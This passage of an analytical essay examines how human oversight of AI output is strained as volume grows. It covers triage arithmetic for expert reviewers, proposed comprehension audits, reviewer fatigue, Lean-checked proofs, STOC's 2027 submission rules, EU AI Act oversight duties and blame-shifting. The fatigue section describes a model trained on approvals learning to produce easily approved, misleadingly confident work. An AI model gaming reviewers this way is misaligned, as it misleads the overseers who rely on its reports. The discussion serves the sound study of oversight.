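Multiplying the growth in code by the fall in the comment rate suggests that reviewers wrote only about 10% to 30% more comments on a typical contributor's work, although that work had nearly tripled. This estimate is rough because it combines a median with a pooled rate. The comment rate might also have fallen because the code was better or because an AI reviewer had already found the faults. But the pattern is what one would expect if reviewers had a fixed amount of attention and spread it over more code.

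### Deciding what the experts read

In a hypothetical organisation, a model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. Two experts check 180 of them and catch 60% of the errors in their share. Ten novices check the other 820 and catch 20% of the errors in theirs. If outputs are assigned at random, the experts receive nine errors on average and catch about five, while the novices receive 41 and catch about eight. Triage, or choosing which outputs go to the experts, can catch more errors without anyone reading more.

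| Arrangement | Errors the experts see | Errors caught, of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts, random assignment | 9 | about 14 |
| Two experts, triage sends them half the errors | 25 | 20 |
| Two experts, triage sends them every error | 50 | 30 |
| Six experts, random assignment | 27 | about 21 |
| Two experts, random assignment, novices catch 36% | 9 | about 20 |

Triage that finds half the errors helps about as much as hiring four more experts. Raising the novices' catch rate from 20% to 36% would help as much, because novices read most of the output. Even perfect triage leaves 20 errors uncaught, since the experts miss 40% of the errors in what they read.

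Growth in volume can cancel these gains. If the model produced 2,000 outputs with 100 errors and the same 12 people read no more than before, they would still catch about 14 errors under random assignment, but the number they missed would rise from 36 to 86.

To send the experts half the errors, triage has to predict errors well enough that about 14% of the experts' pile is wrong, compared with 3% of the novices' pile. A model's own confidence may be nearly good enough for this. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, Claude Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one 73% of the time. If confidence in right and wrong outputs followed bell curves of equal width, sorting outputs by confidence would send the experts about 46% of the errors, and the two groups together would catch 19 errors. But errors that a model makes confidently every time would go to the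 novices, who are less likely than experts to notice them.

Experts should read the outputs where they add most over novices, so triage requires estimating how much harm an error would do and who could catch it, as well as how likely it is. Suppose one kind of output has a 20% chance of a swapped digit, which novices catch 80% of the time and experts 90%. Another has a 5% chance of a conceptual mistake like label leakage, which novices never catch and experts catch 40% of the time. Using an expert instead of a novice catches two more errors per 100 outputs in either case, although the first kind is four times as likely to be wrong. If the conceptual mistake does more harm, experts should read the second kind first.

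An organisation can't learn what triage misses only from the errors it finds, because those exclude any that triage and the novices both missed. It could have experts read a random sample of the outputs that triage did not send them. At an error rate of 3%, a sample of 20 would usually contain one error or none, so the organisation would have to combine many samples to see what triage was missing.

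### Examining the people who approve the work

Bodkin and colleagues propose a check, called a comprehension audit, that does not require experts to read everything. It tests whether the people who approved a piece of AI research or engineering understand it. The proposal is for companies developing the most advanced models, where such understanding is increasingly in doubt. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering in August 2026, and that Claude "led" 26% of the company's model research and development. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a high-level request under human supervision. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can supervise in this sense without understanding the result.

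In an audit, independent specialists choose an important piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained. They study it without telling the team responsible, then call the team to a meeting at short notice. For up to about 90 minutes, the auditors ask what the work does, why the team designed it that way and how it can fail. The team may use AI to find and display files, but not to answer questions.

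At least one person must be able to explain each important aspect of the design, the code and the process. The team needs only good familiarity with the results, because nobody can fully explain why a neural network behaves as it does. A team that fails must pause any release that depends on the work until it fixes the gap. After repeated failures, the company suspends the unit's permission to release anything and withdraws affected releases.

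Auditors could discover a widespread problem from a small sample. If a share f of a company's work would fail an audit, the chance of finding at least one failure in n random audits is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. If f is 25%, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. But they would still have a 58% chance if f were only 5%, so auditors learn more from the number of failures than from whether they found any.

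No company has tried these audits yet. The auditors must be as qualified as the people they examine, so each audit uses the same scarce expertise. Understanding the work also doesn't guarantee catching its errors, as the misread correlation in the experiment by Ma and colleagues showed. Auditors could test both by planting errors in the work beforehand.

Bodkin and colleagues also expect researchers to check more carefully if they might be audited, citing work by Mosier and colleagues on accountability. The evidence for this is weak, because Mosier, Skitka and Heers tried to change pilots' behaviour this way and failed. An audit with a release at stake might have more influence, and a trial could measure that.

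### Protecting reviewers' attention

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents wears down the abilities that oversight depends on, and that developers and employers should treat overseers' needs as seriously as an agent's capabilities. Several of their proposals reduce the demands on overseers' attention. An employer can define in advance what an agent may do without approval, and software can check anything that doesn't need judgement. The agent can also finish a logical unit of work before presenting its changes, so that the reviewer judges related actions together instead of approving each separately.

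Other proposals add friction, for instance by asking reviewers at important moments what assumption their approval rests on. Friction takes time, which matters more when experts are scarce. If a procedure raised the experts' catch rate from 60% to 75% but made each review take a quarter longer, they would catch the same number of errors per day. Friction makes most sense for outputs where a missed error would do the most harm.

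Mitchell and colleagues also want employers to watch for tired reviewers. Faster reviews with unchanged approval rates are one sign of fatigue, and a missed planted error is more direct evidence. An employer could then give the reviewer a break, different work or retraining. But this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and reading times are easy to fake. Planted errors are harder to cheat on because the reviewer has to find them.

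Reviewers' fatigue can also affect the model. If a developer trains a model on users' approvals, a wrong output that a tired reviewer approves counts as a success. In the hypothetical organisation with random assignment, reviewers would approve 36 of the 50 errors. Training on those approvals could teach the model to produce work that is easy to approve, such as confident summaries that leave out a plan's difficulties. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk and do not measure how often it happens.

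They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions for a person to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. That is a reason not to rely on adaptation, but it does not show that the proposed remedies work. Trials in which people decided before seeing the AI's answer had mixed results, and nobody has tested all the measures together.

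Some of the proposals concern the reviewer's job. The person who approves an agent's work should not benefit from its approval, and employers should drop targets that reward volume. Employers should also have reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI, which takes some of their time now but keeps them skilled enough to review later.

### Proofs that a program can check

Mathematics has a partial solution to the shortage of reviewers. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that checks every step of a proof against fixed logical rules. Once it accepts a proof, nobody needs to reread the steps to know they are valid, no matter how long the proof is or whether a person or an AI wrote it.

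People still have to check that the formal statement says what they intend. In Lean, for example, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero, so 3 − 5 + 5 equals 5 and not 3. Someone who forgets this may write a statement that differs from the intended theorem, and Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. A reviewer also has to check that the proof does not rest on extra assumptions. These checks take expertise, but the statement and its definitions are usually far shorter than the proof, so a few experts can vouch for many more results than if they had to read every proof.

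People can check that a proof is correct without understanding it. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a version for Lean, software that checks proofs. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, it is very hard to find approximate solutions even slightly better than those the standard methods give. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes how Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, studied the proof with other leading specialists and GPT-6 Astra. Moshkovitz then explained it in talks at two research centres. Learning the proof well enough to teach it therefore took the time of some of the few people best able to understand it.

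Theoretical computer scientists are now trying to make authors do more of this work. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference, received about 800 papers in each of the previous two years. Its organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, according to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, and feared that many authors would be unable to explain results AI had produced for them. The public list shows 1,665 submissions.

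The new rules limit each author to five papers and make submissions public under the authors' names. STOC's *Call for Papers* asks for proofs that readers can fully verify and a clear account of the main ideas within the first 10 to 12 pages. The committee may reject a paper without full review if its central ideas are too hard to find. Authors and reviewers may use AI but must disclose substantial use.

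Each paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which a visible human author explains the problem, the main ideas and the difficulties. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper because of a poor talk, without considering the paper's technical merits. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, which is realistic because 1,665 videos at 25 minutes each would last about 694 hours, or seven hours for each of the 99 committee members even if only one person watched each video.

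The video takes less work than an oral examination but is easier to pass without understanding, because an author can rehearse it and nobody asks follow-up questions. The five-paper limit can't stop more authors from submitting. STOC calls the rules experiments, and authors won't learn the committee's decisions until February 2027, so it is too early to say whether the rules improved reviewing.

Most research has no equivalent of Lean. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two research questions that human researchers had already answered in work that was still unpublished. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the human researchers rejected both results. Those researchers were unusually well placed to judge because they had worked through the same questions, though they may also have favoured their own approach.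 Two questions are too few to show how often agents fail, but the study illustrates why it is difficult to rely on experts for open-ended work. The people best able to judge a result may be the few who have already done the research, and for a new question, nobody may have done it.

### Legal duties and blame

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, credit and education. Article 14 requires a design that lets the overseer understand the system's abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, and override or stop the system. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Separate checks matter because the pairs in Skitka's flight simulator, who shared a screen, caught no more errors than individuals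 did.

Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. Under the Act, most of these duties were originally to start in August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

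The Act doesn't set a minimum catch rate, so an organisation could appoint a trained reviewer with full authority who still misses most errors. Mitchell and colleagues criticise governance rules in general on similar grounds, saying they list what overseers must do but seldom address whether a person can realistically do it at every decision. The Act's high-risk duties also don't cover most everyday drafting and coding, where much of the growth in output is occurring.

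Passi and Singh object that naming an overseer can shift blame to that person without giving them more power. They use the term "moral crumple zone" because the overseer absorbs the blame for a failure that the system's builders or the employer made likely, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. When OpenAI introduced an agent in ChatGPT, for instance, it told users they were "always in control", which casts them as responsible for what the agent does.

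The ten novices in the hypothetical organisation would be in this position. With random assignment, each would approve about three errors in every batch of 82 outputs, mostly because they did not know enough to recognise them, and disciplining them would not teach them to. The managers who decided how much the model produced and who checked it would have more influence over how many errors got through.

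This is a reason to change how organisations assign responsibility, but they still need to name reviewers because someone needs clear authority to stop a faulty output. Passi and Singh want employers to require access to the records and an independent review after an incident. Bodkin and colleagues would make the organisation bear the consequences of a failed audit and forbid it from punishing the people who took part.

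Blame can also make checking worse. Reviewers who fear punishment for missed errors, but cannot recognise them, can protect themselves by rejecting more outputs, whether correct or not. If the ten novices rejected an extra 10% of the correct outputs they saw, someone would have to redo or recheck about 78 pieces of good work in every batch of 1,000.
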